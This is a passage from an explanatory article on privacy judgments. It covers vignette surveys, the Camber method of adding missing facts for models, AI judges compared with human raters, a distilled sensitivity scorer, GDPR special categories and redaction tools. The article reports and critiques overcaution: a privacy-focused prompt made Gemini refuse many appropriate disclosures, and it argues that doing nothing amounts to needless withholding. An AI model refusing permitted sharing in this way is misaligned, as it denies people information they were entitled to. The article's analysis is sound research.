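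The other explanation is that people did not take in all seven details. The researchers tried requiring participants to spend at least five seconds on each vignette, but dropped the rule after a pilot because people liked the survey less. In another part of the survey, which named one use of the chat history at a time, answers varied much more. Average willingness was 47.7 for improving search results and 26.6 for making the user's social media posts more popular. The 21-point gap suggests that users do care about purpose when it is the only thing that changes.

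The results on consent are consistent with Gerdon's, since the exact form of consent mattered little in both studies. Opt-in and opt-out did about equally well in Gerdon's vignettes, which always informed people and let them refuse. Among the ChatGPT users, there was little difference between being asked and being informed, and the drop came when they learned nothing at all. Users with stronger general privacy concerns did not react more strongly to missing consent than other users did, which fits Martin and Nissenbaum's doubts about sorting people by general attitude.

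### Missing facts and different standards

These experiments measure how the average rating changes when a detail changes, but they are less informative about whether two people who read the same details agree. Tran and colleagues' design allows 10,080 different vignettes, more than the 9,000 sets of ratings they collected, so few people can have judged the same one. Gerdon's 33 vignettes each received about 200 ratings in the first round, so they are better suited to studying agreement.

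Two people may disagree about a disclosure because they filled gaps in the description differently or because they apply different standards to the same facts. Both causes can operate together, as in a hypothetical case where people read that a colleague told the manager about an employee's illness. Suppose half of the readers assume that the employee consented, and 90% of them accept the disclosure, while only 10% of the other readers do. Overall, half accept it, and two randomly chosen readers disagree 50% of the time (2 × 0.5 × 0.5).

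Now the researcher tells every reader that the employee had consented. 90% accept the disclosure, and two readers chosen at random disagree only 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). The missing fact caused 32 percentage points of the original disagreement, and different standards account for the remaining 18.

More detail can also increase disagreement, by revealing a difference in values that a short description hid. If 90% of people reject "a company reads your messages", but only half still reject it on learning that the company is looking for signs of suicide risk, the chance that two randomly chosen people disagree rises from 18% to 50%.

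### Filling in the facts for a model

Language models also have to fill in missing details about a situation. *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts* (Yi, Suciu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an insurance agent who replies to a coworker's direct message on Slack, a workplace app, with information about clients' insurance. The dataset labels this inappropriate. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro approved it, on the assumption that the channel was secure and the company had the usual security rules. Given those assumptions, its answer is reasonable.

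Yi and colleagues at Google developed a method called Camber to find such assumptions and replace them with stated facts. They started from two sets of test cases, PrivacyLens and ConfAIde. PrivacyLens has 493 cases, each described by the five parameters. ConfAIde comes from *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (2023), and its first stage asks models, without giving any context, how sensitive people would consider ten items from the Pew survey. Yi and colleagues used 270 of ConfAIde's more detailed stories, in which someone has a reason to reveal another person's secret.

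All of these cases involved inappropriate sharing, so a model that always refused would have scored perfectly. The researchers therefore added a matching case of appropriate sharing for each one, which doubled the sets to 986 and 540 cases.

Camber then works in four steps:

1. A model judges each case and gives a short reason.
2. Two researchers read a sample of the reasons and sort the assumptions in them into nine kinds.
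3. For each kind, a model adds a relevant fact to every case, such as whether the clients had consented.
4. Models judge the expanded cases.

The most common assumption, found in 79 of 120 PrivacyLens examples, was about whether the information was sensitive at all. Others included whether the channel was suitable (49), whether sharing was standard practice (29), whether the data subject had consented (23) and what the purpose was (16).

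The researchers measured precision and recall. Precision is the share of a model's approvals that are appropriate according to the dataset, so low precision means a lot of unwanted disclosure. Recall is the share of appropriate cases that the model approved, so low recall means a lot of needless withholding. The table gives Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on the expanded PrivacyLens set.

| What the researchers added | Precision | Recall |
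|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.5% | 69.0% |
| Neutral detail about the type of data | 93.9% | 72.2% |
| Neutral detail about the data subject | 86.1% | 61.5% |
| A fact about whether the recipient had permission | 96.9% | 76.9% |
| A fact about whether the information was sensitive | 97.4% | 89.9% |
| A fact about consent | 99.8% | 91.3% |

Facts about consent helped most. They reduced the number of inappropriate disclosures Gemini approved from about 53 to about one, and the number of appropriate disclosures it refused from about 153 to about 43. On the ConfAIde set, where precision was already 100%, they raised recall from 73.7% to 87.0%. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also improved.

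Rewording the instructions was much less effective. When the researchers told Gemini to consider privacy norms, its precision on PrivacyLens rose to 91.3%, but its recall fell to 40.6%. It had the same facts as before but refused more often. All three models date from early 2025. A more capable model may predict more accurately what usually applies, but no model can determine from the description of the Slack message whether the clients had consented.

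The size of the improvement is misleading, though, because the researchers wrote the added facts to fit the answers. The new fact made a case look worse if the dataset counted it as inappropriate, and better if the dataset counted it as appropriate. The instructions ruled out words such as "sensitive" that would have given the answer away, but each fact still pointed towards it. Neutral details helped little on average and sometimes made the results worse. Yi and colleagues state that their additions are not meant to mirror what real users would say. A real user asked about the Slack message might say that the clients had agreed, which would make the dataset's answer wrong.

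In another result that supports this, Yi and colleagues found that a fact about consent helped about as much when the model had not mentioned consent as when it had. If Camber worked by filling the particular gap in a model's reasoning, the fact should have helped most when the model had mentioned consent. Yi and colleagues think this is because the reasons models give do not reliably reflect how they reached a decision. It may also be that any fact that favours the right answer helps, whatever the gap was.

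### What remains when the facts are clear

Camber checks whether models match a single answer for each case, chosen by the dataset's creators or the researchers. The data doesn't show whether people would all agree on a case or split evenly, so a model could match every answer even if half the public disagreed with many of them.

A different experiment would be needed to test whether the missing facts also explain why people disagree with each other. One group would judge the original cases, and two others would judge versions with a fact added, such as "the clients agreed" for one group and "the clients refused" for the other. If agreement across the cases, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, were low in the first group and high in the other two, missing facts would explain most of the disagreement. If it stayed low in all three, people would be applying different standards.

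Gerdon's results suggest that both sources matter. Among people who read the same kinds of vignette, those who trusted the recipient were more accepting in all three countries, and those with strong general privacy concerns were less so. These are correlations, so they do not establish what caused the difference. Trust is partly a belief about facts the reader does not know, such as whether a company will really delete a record when someone refuses, and a vignette cannot settle that for a reader who doubts the company's word.

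Acceptance was also higher among people who agreed that a greater benefit to society can justify invading individuals' privacy. That is much closer to a difference in values. Two people could know exactly what a hospital will do with a patient's record and trust it to keep every promise, but still disagree about whether it should have the record.

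## People and AI judges rating the same texts

Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?*, paid £2,031 for 13,540 human ratings of how private some texts were. They estimate that 16,250 ratings of the same texts by language models cost them less than $20. Because AI ratings cost so much less, researchers who need to check many outputs for privacy problems often use an AI judge, a language model that scores texts or responses in place of a human rater. The saving is worthwhile only if the judge's scores resemble people's. Because people disagree with each other, a judge's scores may also be close to the average human score but not to any one person's scores.

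### The raters behind an early benchmark

Later benchmarks, including PrivacyLens, built on ConfAIde. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* reports that five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, answered each item in the first three of ConfAIde's four stages. In stage 1, the workers rated the ten Pew items. In stage 2, they rated whether a flow of information, such as a doctor collecting health details to make a diagnosis, met their expectations. The researchers described each flow in a single sentence and again as a short story. In stage 3, the workers chose between a reply that gave away someone's secret and one that did not mention it.

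| Stage | Agreement between pairs of workers | Krippendorff's alpha | GPT-4's correlation with the workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Types of information | 70.7% | 0.23 | 0.86 |
| 2: Flows in one sentence | 76.9% | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| 2: Flows as short stories | 74.6% | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| 3: Keeping a secret | 90.8% | 0.07 | 0.10 |

All four alphas are low, but stage 3 differs from the others in that two workers gave different answers only 9.2% of the time. An alpha of 0.07 means that chance would have produced a rate of 0.092 / (1 − 0.07), or 9.9%. With two options, this happens when about 5% of all votes are for revealing the secret (2 × 0.052 × 0.948 = 0.099). These few votes were spread almost at random across the stories. Only 9 of the 270 stories got a majority for revealing the secret, each by three votes to two. GPT-4's correlation of 0.10 at this stage is hard to interpret because the workers'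 answers varied so little.

In the first two stages, the researchers used the average of the five answers as the human view. They report that these averages correlated at 0.85 with those from Martin and Nissenbaum's earlier study, which they take as a sign of consensus. But as with the comparisons between countries, averages can match even when individual people disagree.

### 677 people and 250 texts

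Meisenbacher and colleagues collected many more ratings per text. They took 25 texts from each of ten public collections: blogs, emails from the energy company Enron, medical questions, a mental health forum, Trustpilot reviews, tweets, Yelp reviews, and three sets of Reddit posts (confessions, requests for legal advice and posts about mental health). For seven of the collections, they trained a small model to guess who wrote each text (or, for Trustpilot, the writer's gender). They then picked texts from across the model's full range of confidence, so that the sample would include both anonymous and revealing writing. They chose the texts from the other three collections at random.

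Participants came from 45 countries, with 42% from Europe and 35% from Africa. Each rated 20 texts, two from each collection, so each text received about 55 ratings. The scale ran from 1 ("harmless"), for a text with no identifiers or sensitive information, to 5 ("extremely private"), for one that clearly should not be public. Alpha was 0.39.

That figure means large gaps on a five-point scale. The ratings had a standard deviation of 1.4, so the squared gap between any two ratings in the pool averages about 2 × 1.4², or 3.9. With an alpha of 0.39, the squared gap between two ratings of the same text averages 61% of that, or 2.4, which corresponds to a typical difference of about a point and a half. (This treats alpha as if it used squared distances, so it is approximate.)

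Meisenbacher and colleagues also report an average alpha of 0.54 between pairs of participants, and conclude that two people usually agree more than the whole sample does. This figure deserves little weight because, if the texts were assigned roughly at random, two people had only about 1.6 texts in common (10 × 2 × 2/25), far too few to measure their agreement.

Agreement also varied between groups. The third column below, calculated from the group sizes, shows how many ratings each text received from the group.

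| Group | People | Ratings per text | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 69 | 5.5 | 0.49 |
| Europe | 287 | 23.0 | 0.45 |
| Oceania | 24 | 1.9 | 0.44 |
| South America | 26 | 2.1 | 0.41 |
| Asia | 35 | 2.8 | 0.39 |
| Africa | 236 | 18.9 | 0.31 |
| Associate's degree | 24 | 1.9 | 0.44 |
| High school | 96 | 7.7 | 0.43 |
| Bachelor's degree | 324 | 25.9 | 0.40 |
| Master's degree | 182 | 14.6 | 0.40 |
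| Doctorate | 51 | 4.1 | 0.22 |

The difference between Europe and Africa is the most reliable because both groups are large. The texts may explain it, since several come from American companies or American versions of websites, but the survey cannot confirm this. The figure for people with doctorates is strikingly low, but it comes from only about four ratings per text. Differences by age and gender were small.

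The groups' average ratings, by contrast, were nearly identical, at 2.4 for both Europeans and Africans and 2.5 for people with doctorates. A judge that reproduced these averages perfectly would therefore miss the main difference between the groups, which is how much their members agree with each other.

Participants disagreed partly because they understood "private" differently. Of the 677, 479 explained how they had decided. Some looked for names, places and usernames, others went by topic, and others considered how embarrassed the writer would be. One wrote, "If you cannot identify the person, I always chose harmless." In one of the texts, a woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder describes her guilt about being a burden on her husband. She names nobody, so this participant's rule would make the text a 1, while someone who rates by topic could easily choose 4 or 5. The scale's definitions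 mention both identifiers and sensitive content, so they do little to settle the matter. This kind of disagreement might shrink if researchers asked about identifiability and sensitivity separately.

### Close to the average, but not to individuals

Meisenbacher and colleagues gave 13 models the same scale, had each model rate every text five times, and averaged the results. The models agreed strongly with the average human rating of each text but much less with individual participants. Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models*, later tested another model, Mistral Large 3, on the same 250 texts. Its agreement (alpha) was 0.716 with the human average and 0.502 with individuals.

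The second figure reflects a limit on any judge that gives one score per text, not only on AI models. If alpha approximates the correlation between two people's ratings, a judge that gave every text its true average rating would still correlate at only √0.39, or 0.62, with a typical individual, because the rest of each person's rating depends on the person and can't be predicted from the text.

The study also found that models rated texts as more private than people did, averaging 2.6 against 2.4. Models chose 3 and 4 more often, while people preferred 1 and 2. Meisenbacher and colleagues describe this as a slight tendency to overestimate, but not all models show it. The table gives average ratings for six models.

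| Rater | All texts | Mental health forum | Blogs | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.1 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.5 | 4.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2.7 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.6 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 3.2 |

The overrating comes mainly from the four smallest open models, which averaged between 2.9 and 3.6. The other nine averaged 2.3, slightly below the human figure. Llama 3.2 1B rated even tweets at 3.2, nearly the same as posts about mental illness.

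The stronger models instead exaggerated the contrast between kinds of text. No model rated the mental health forum lower than people did, and two rated it more than a point higher. GPT-4.1 rated all 25 tweets as harmless, although people gave tweets an average of 1.6. A redaction tool that relied on such a judge would tend to remove too much from support forums and too little from social media, and the judge's overall average would hide both errors.

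For every collection, at least one of the 13 models came within 0.1 of the human average. But it was not always the same model, so someone choosing a judge in advance would not know which to pick. All 13 date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may behave differently.

### Ninety drafts by GPT-5

AI judges did much worse in the study by Wu and colleagues, the source of the childcare example, than in the other study. Wu and colleagues took 90 random scenarios from PrivacyLens and told GPT-5 to carry out the task in each one while being careful about privacy. Then 94 adults in the United States each judged five of the resulting drafts, so about five people judged each draft. They answered three questions about helpfulness and four about privacy: how sensitive the information was, how willing they would be to share it with a language model, whether the draft respected privacy norms, and whether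 it respected their own preferences.

Participants found that the draft complied with privacy norms 78% of the time and with their own preferences over 82% of the time. Even so, agreement between participants was low, with an alpha of 0.36 across the helpfulness and privacy questions. In 30% of scenarios, participants chose opposite ends of the scale when asked about privacy norms. One participant objected to an email because it contained information they thought should only be discussed face to face, while another accepted it because it left out sensitive details.

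Five models then served as AI judges. Each answered the same questions five times per draft, with instructions to imagine being the person in the scenario. Wu and colleagues compared the judges' and participants' average scores using Spearman's correlation, which depends only on how each side ranks the items.

| Judge | Alpha across its own five runs | Correlation with people: helpfulness | Correlation with people: privacy |
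|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Qwen-3 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Gemma-3 | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.3 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| All five together | 0.78 (between judges) | 0.33 | 0.59 |

Wu and colleagues summarise the correlations as 0.24 to 0.68, a range that combines helpfulness with privacy and omits Mistral's 0.07, which is not significantly different from zero. For privacy alone, the range is 0.07 to 0.68. GPT-5 came closest to people's views even though it was judging its own drafts.

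The privacy correlations may also overstate how closely the models' ratings match people's, because each one combines four questions. Qwen-3 answered "agree" for every scenario when asked whether the draft respected personal preferences, so its answers to that question can't be used to tell a good draft from a bad one. Its overall privacy correlation was still 0.62. Part of that figure could come from differences between the questions, for instance if both people and models tend to give higher answers to one question than to another.

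### Why the results differ

Meisenbacher and colleagues conclude that models capture the average human view, while Wu and colleagues conclude that models estimate it poorly. Both can be right, because the judges in the second study had a harder task.

The texts in the first study ranged from restaurant reviews to confessions, so a judge could come close to the average human rating just by recognising the kind of text. The correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and people's is 0.97, calculated from the published averages for the ten collections. The judges in the second study had to make finer distinctions, because all the drafts dealt with sensitive situations and the same model had written them under the same instructions.

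A narrow range of ratings lowers a correlation even if the judge is just as accurate. Suppose the true averages of a set of texts have a variance of 1 and the judge's errors have a variance of 0.25. The judge's correlation with the true averages is √(1/1.25), or 0.89. If the variance of the true averages is only 0.1 and the errors stay the same, the correlation falls to √(0.1/0.35), or 0.53.

Both studies include a model called Mistral 7B, which allows a rough check on why their results differ. Its correlation with people was 0.07 on the privacy questions about GPT-5's drafts, while Loiseau and colleagues report an alpha of 0.563 between Mistral 7B and the human average on the 250 varied texts. The measures differ, and the model versions may too, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that much of the contrast between the studies comes from the task.

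The questions differed too. A judge rating sensitivity only has to consider what a text contains, while one deciding whether a draft respects privacy norms also has to consider who will receive it and what the task requires.

### How much of the gap is noise

An average of five ratings depends heavily on which five people gave them. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates how reliable such an average is, meaning what share of its variation reflects real differences between the items. If r is the reliability of one person's ratings and k is the number of raters, then

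reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With alpha as an estimate of r, the average of five raters at 0.36 has a reliability of (5 × 0.36) / (1 + 4 × 0.36) = 1.8 / 2.44, or about 0.74. Even a perfect judge's ratings should correlate with such averages at no more than about 0.86, the square root of that reliability. With 55 raters at 0.39, as in the study by Meisenbacher and colleagues, reliability is 0.97 and the maximum expected correlation is almost 0.99.

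GPT-5's correlation of 0.68 on privacy is well below the ceiling of 0.86, and every correlation on helpfulness is below 0.35, so noise in the human averages does not fully explain the gap. Dividing a correlation by the ceiling estimates what it would be if the human averages were perfectly reliable. For GPT-5, this gives 0.79 (0.68 / 0.86) on privacy and 0.40 (0.34 / 0.86) on helpfulness. GPT-5 therefore followed the average person fairly well on privacy, and a study with more raters would probably have found a higher correlation. Mistral's correlation would rise only from 0.07 to 0.08.

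The ceiling is approximate because alpha is not quite the reliability that the formula requires, the correlations compare ranks, and the single alpha of 0.36 covers both helpfulness and privacy. Alpha for the privacy questions alone could be lower, which would lower the ceiling, but it would have to be about 0.15 for noise to explain GPT-5's correlation of 0.68 entirely. For noise to explain the helpfulness result entirely, alpha for those questions would have to be below 0.03, which is hard to believe.

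A measured correlation can exceed such a ceiling. In stage 1 of ConfAIde, which had five raters and an alpha of 0.23, the ceiling was 0.77, but GPT-4's correlation was 0.86. With only ten items, a correlation can easily come out that far above or below its true value.

Noise can also include mistakes. In *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (2026), eight annotators followed a written guideline to label model outputs on three privacy criteria. On the ten items that all eight labelled, pairs of annotators agreed on all three criteria only 39.5% of the time. The items had reference answers, so some annotators must have misapplied the guideline. On one criterion, the annotators were right 65.4% of the time, and each of two AI judges was right on 7 of the 10 items. A judge's disagreement with any one of these annotators would be weak evidence against the judge.

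People can also agree closely when they rate the same texts. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators rated 300 responses, and the average correlation between pairs of annotators was 0.967. When people agree this closely, noise in their ratings is unlikely to explain why an AI judge would rate the texts differently.

### What the judges missed

Some of the remaining gap in the study by Wu and colleagues comes from AI judges misreading the material, which is a mistake under any view of privacy. In one scenario, a friend named Emily asks for job-hunting tips, and GPT-5 drafts a reply with news about another friend's upcoming interview. Four of five participants noticed that this did not answer the question, but all five judges rated the draft as helpful in all 25 runs. In another scenario, all five participants flagged credit card details as sensitive, while Mistral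 wrote in its explanation that there was no explicitly sensitive information such as financial data.

Other differences were about values or norms. AI judges sometimes treated clients' first names as fine to share when participants did not. The judges and participants had noticed the same names, so a judge with better reading comprehension would not necessarily agree with the participants.

AI judges agree with people much more closely on whether a leak occurred at all. *MuPPET* (2026), a benchmark for assistants in group conversations, compared an AI judge with a human evaluator on 103 outputs from three models and found a Cohen's kappa between 0.87 and 0.92. In *CI-Work* (2026), which tests AI agents in company settings, the judge agreed with the majority of three annotators in 88% of cases on whether an agent had used a sensitive piece of information. In 38 of the 43 mismatches, the annotators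 had found such a use and the judge had not, so the benchmark's leakage rates are probably somewhat too low.

These results support using AI judges to count leaks after someone has decided what counts as a leak. They are not evidence that an AI judge can make that decision, which Wu and colleagues' participants disagreed about.

### Judges that agree with each other

AI judges agree with each other far more than people do. In the study by Meisenbacher and colleagues, alpha was 0.84 among the seven proprietary models and 0.98 among the three from OpenAI. The open models agreed much less (0.37), mainly because of the small ones. Alpha was 0.83 between the two largest open models and 0.13 between the two smallest. A more detailed prompt that defined each point on the scale raised alpha across all 13 models only from 0.54 to 0.58.

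Meisenbacher and colleagues suggest that models may generally be more objective than humans at evaluating privacy, but their data show only that the models are more consistent. The models agree with each other partly because they all follow the wording of the scale. Nearly all their explanations dealt with sensitivity and identifiability, the two ideas in the prompt, while people also considered embarrassment, topic and what they thought the writer would want. A model can also be consistent without being objective, as Qwen-3 was when it answered "agree" every time in the other study.

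In *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026), three models sorted passages from privacy policies into categories and agreed with a kappa of 0.858. On an older set labelled by people, a model's answers matched the majority label 81.3% of the time when the three annotators were unanimous and 57.7% of the time when they disagreed. Agreement between models therefore does not mean that people would agree.

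Pooling several AI judges did not reproduce the range of human opinion when Wu and colleagues combined all 25 ratings per draft. On the question about personal preferences, Qwen-3 always chose "agree", while the other models' answers ranged from "strongly disagree" to "agree", so the pool had the same three-point spread for every scenario. People's answers, by contrast, were close together for some drafts and far apart for others. Pooling did not improve the averages either, since the five judges together had a privacy correlation of 0.59, lower than that of GPT-5 alone. Running one model repeatedly adds even less variety. On the main helpfulness rating, Qwen-3's five runs were identical for 99% of scenarios and GPT-5's for 72%, while participants all agreed on only 6%.

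Models are not always this uniform. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) found that leading models disagree substantially about what an agent should have included until they are given human annotations. Even when models disagree with each other, they may not reflect the disagreement between people.

One response is to report results separately for items that people agree on and items that divide them. *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models* (2025) did this with five raters and found that models matched the majority relatively well where agreement was strong. It suggests that a model should perhaps take no action when people's opinions vary. That may be sensible for a robot about to enter an occupied room, but when the action is sending requested information, everyone who would have sent it would consider doing nothing to be needless withholding.

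Low human agreement also makes it easier for a bad judge to pass as a good one. *AltRA-Test* (2026) is a statistical test of whether an AI judge can replace human annotators, and it is more lenient when the annotators disagree more. In simulations, a judge that answered at random never passed when human agreement was above 0.1, but sometimes passed when it was lower. The paper therefore recommends using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. If that threshold can be compared with the alphas in the other studies, agreement is high enough for the 250 texts and GPT-5's drafts, but too low for two of ConfAIde's four sets of answers.

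Another simulation in the same work divided the annotators into a larger and a smaller group with different views. A judge that followed the larger group usually passed, while a judge that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated. Passing such a test is evidence that a judge represents the majority, but it gives people in the minority no assurance that the judge represents them.

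### Putting the scores into a small model

Another drawback of large judges for privacy work is that using one often means sending the sensitive text to another company. Loiseau and colleagues addressed this through distillation, which trains a small model to reproduce a large model's answers. They had Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters, rate about 200,000 texts from the same ten collections on the same scale, leaving out the 250 that people had rated, and then trained smaller models on these ratings. The best of these has about 150 million parameters and can run on a user's own device.

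The student model gave the same rating as its teacher for 74.9% of new texts, and most of its errors on the middle ratings were by one point. On the 250 texts, its agreement with the human average (alpha 0.737) was slightly higher than the teacher's (0.716). Loiseau and colleagues suggest that training on many examples smoothed out random variation in the teacher's answers, but they did not test this, and a difference of 0.021 on 250 texts could also be chance. The student's alpha with individual people was 0.514, about the same as the teacher's.

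The small model therefore estimates the average sensitivity rating about as well as the large one and is far more practical. Loiseau and colleagues also used the small model to measure how well redaction works on 555 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. Experts had marked direct identifiers in these judgments, such as names, and indirect ones, such as age, nationality and profession.

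| Version of the judgments | Average score | Scored as harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.25 | 25.2% |
| Direct identifiers removed | 2.91 | 30.5% |
| Indirect identifiers removed | 3.02 | 28.5% |
| Both removed | 1.39 | 84.1% |
| 30% of words removed at random | 3.56 | 17.3% |

Removing both kinds of identifier lowered the score by 1.86 points, far more than the 0.57-point sum of their separate effects. This makes sense because a nationality and a profession reveal less about someone without a name, and vice versa.

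The last row is more troubling because random deletion raised the score, even though deleting words cannot reveal more about anyone. Loiseau and colleagues included this row as a check. Since random deletion did not lower the score, they took the result as evidence that the model responds to which words are missing. Perhaps the score rose because a text full of gaps resembles a secret document. A tool that used this score to compare redactions could penalise the one that revealed less. Loiseau and colleagues warn that the score captures perceived sensitivity and does not measure the risk that someone will identify a person.

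Distillation also removes what remained of the human disagreement. About 55 people rated each of the 250 texts, so the original data show which texts divide readers. The small model learned from one rating per text, supplied by one judge. It calculates a probability for each of the five ratings, but these probabilities reflect uncertainty about which rating Mistral Large 3 would give, rather than disagreement among people. If Mistral Large 3 reliably gave a 3 to texts that split people evenly between 1 and 5, the small model could confidently rate such a text 3.

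This matters for a writing assistant that warns users about private details, one of the uses Loiseau and colleagues propose. Suppose it warns whenever the score is 3 or more. People's ratings of the mental health forum had an average of 3.2 and a standard deviation of 1.3. If they roughly followed a bell curve, about three in ten were a 1 or a 2, and about one in six was a 5. A typical post would trigger the same warning for everyone, although some readers saw nothing private in it and others thought it should never have been public. Training on the full set of human ratings would let a model estimate how many people hold each view, but many people would have to rate each text, and AI judges were supposed to avoid that expense.

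## Fixed lists in law, redaction software and AI developers' rules

Once someone has written a list of protected details, nobody has to rate each new text. The list names categories, such as "health" or "phone number", and a person or a program looks for details that belong to one of them. The rule then determines what happens to each match. For example, a law may forbid companies to use it, and a program may mask it. Whoever writes the list decides in advance what counts as private for everyone, although people still disagree about it.

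### Special categories in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers all personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person. Article 9 gives extra protection to "special categories" of it:

- racial or ethnic origin
- political opinions
- religious or philosophical beliefs
- trade union membership
- genetic and biometric data
- health
- sex life and sexual orientation

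An organisation may not process such data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Other personal data also needs a legal ground, but there are more to choose from. An organisation that handles special categories on a large scale also has to assess the risks and appoint a data protection officer. Schomakers, Lidynia and colleagues (2021) explain in *Putting Privacy into Perspective* that the categories are all closely tied to fundamental rights and that other people can use them to discriminate.

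A diagnosis in a patient's file clearly falls under "health", but a receipt for insulin is harder to classify, because it doesn't name an illness but a reader can guess one from it. The EU's Court of Justice reads Article 9 broadly enough to include such indirect information. In its *Lindenapotheke* judgment of 2024, it held that the details customers enter when they order medicines from an online pharmacy are health data, even if the medicine needs no prescription.

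The European Commission came close to proposing a narrower definition in late 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. Under a leaked draft, data would have belonged to a special category only if it "directly revealed" the trait, according to an assessment quoted in IAPP's *European Commission proposes significant reforms to GDPR, AI Act*. Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* explains that a record of visits to a health clinic or a political website would have lost its special protection, while the statement "I am Muslim" would have kept it. Anu Talus, who chairs the board of EU data protection authorities, called changes to the special categories "concerning". The Commission then dropped the narrower definition from its official proposal, as Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI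 laws* reports.

The official proposal would still relax Article 9 for companies that develop or deploy AI, according to Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus*. One exception covers sensitive data that ends up in an AI system incidentally. For example, a developer who collects millions of web pages will gather information about strangers' illnesses and beliefs without looking for it. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* notes that the EU's data protection authorities asked in February 2026 for clarity on the scope of this exception.

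The member states agreed on their own position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they want to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data. The Council still has to agree on a text with the European Parliament.

The argument over inferred traits is hard to settle because both readings have a serious drawback. If Article 9 covers only direct statements, a company can avoid it by storing clinic visits instead of diagnoses. If it also covers clues, the categories have no clear limit, since a surname may suggest someone's ethnic origin and a shopping basket may suggest a pregnancy. The court's reading protects people better but makes the list less predictable, which weakens one of the main reasons for having it.

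### Where the law and the public differ

Schomakers and colleagues had 601 German internet users rate 40 types of data from "not sensitive at all" to "very sensitive", and compared the ratings with the legal list. The table shows where the averages fell for some of these types.

| Data type | Special category? | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Financial account numbers | No | Very sensitive |
| Location | No | Sensitive |
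| Medical history | Yes | Sensitive |
| Fingerprint | Yes | Sensitive |
| Sexual preferences | Yes | Rather sensitive |
| Political affiliation | Yes | Rather not sensitive |
| Religion | Yes | Rather not sensitive |

Medical history and fingerprints are sensitive both under the law and in the public's view. The two differ most on account numbers, which people rate among the most sensitive but which aren't on the legal list, and on religion and politics, which are on the list but which people rate low.

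Belen-Saglam and colleagues found a similar contrast between regulators and citizens in the UK. Their respondents considered political affiliation, sexual orientation and union membership about as sensitive as weight, and much less sensitive than income or a credit score. Religion and ethnic origin ranked even lower, alongside marital status and occupation.

Japanese law requires special care with data about matters such as race, religion, medical history and criminal records. In *Perceived Risk and Desired Protection*, Fukuta, Murata and Orito surveyed 420 people in March 2019 about four kinds of data, two of which they class as legally sensitive. Respondents estimated the likelihood of five bad outcomes, including discrimination, embarrassment and exposure to criminals, and how much each would harm them. Multiplying the likelihood by the harm gave a risk score. Respondents also rated how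 much legal regulation they wanted.

The researchers then ranked each person's four answers from 1 (lowest) to 4 (highest) and averaged the ranks. If people saw no difference between the kinds of data, every average would be 2.5.

| Data | Legally sensitive? | Perceived risk | Desired legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finances | No | 2.75 | 2.91 |
| Health | Yes | 2.51 | 2.66 |
| Shopping and services used | No | 2.43 | 2.29 |
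| Political orientation | Yes | 2.31 | 2.13 |

Financial data ranked significantly higher than the other three on both questions. Political orientation ranked last, but the difference from shopping data was not statistically significant. Fukuta and colleagues suggest that the legal definition of sensitive data may need replacing.

A low average sensitivity rating can hide a serious risk to a minority. Suppose 95 people in 100 belong to the majority religion, have little to fear from revealing it, and rate religion 2 out of 6 for sensitivity, while the other five face discrimination and rate it 6. The average is 2.2, so religion would appear not very sensitive, even though the five could lose their jobs if their religion were disclosed. Schomakers and colleagues use this argument to defend Article 9 of the GDPR.

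The argument is plausible, but these surveys don't test it, because none compares the ratings of minorities with those of everyone else. Belen-Saglam and colleagues say only that religion and ethnic origin might have scored higher in a survey of ethnic minorities. Their respondents' explanations give the argument some support, since several called race, religion or sexual orientation sensitive because disclosure could expose someone to prejudice.

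Discrimination also can't explain why Article 9 leaves out financial data when people in all three countries guard it so closely. Schomakers and colleagues think the public is worried about fraud and other immediate losses, while lawmakers have to consider long-term harm to individuals and to democracy. The GDPR separately requires all personal data to be kept secure in proportion to the risk, so bank details do have legal protection against theft. The omission of location data is a more serious gap. A separate EU directive mainly restricts its use by communications providers, such as phone companies, and Schomakers and colleagues recommend stronger protection.

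### How a detector labels text

Redaction programs use different lists from lawmakers. *SurrogateShield* (2026) describes how Microsoft's Presidio, which many companies use, combines fixed patterns with a model that recognises names. Patterns can find email addresses by their format, but names have no fixed format, so Presidio uses a model trained on examples to find them. It then masks each match or replaces it with a placeholder or a code.

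OpenAI's Privacy Filter, released in April 2026, uses a small language model for the whole task. It can run on a laptop, so the text does not have to go to another company. In its model card, OpenAI (2026) defines eight labels:

| Label | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Person | Names, usernames and handles of private people |
| Address | Locations associated with a private person |
| Email | Addresses for personal communication or that identify a private person |
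| Phone | Numbers associated with a private person |
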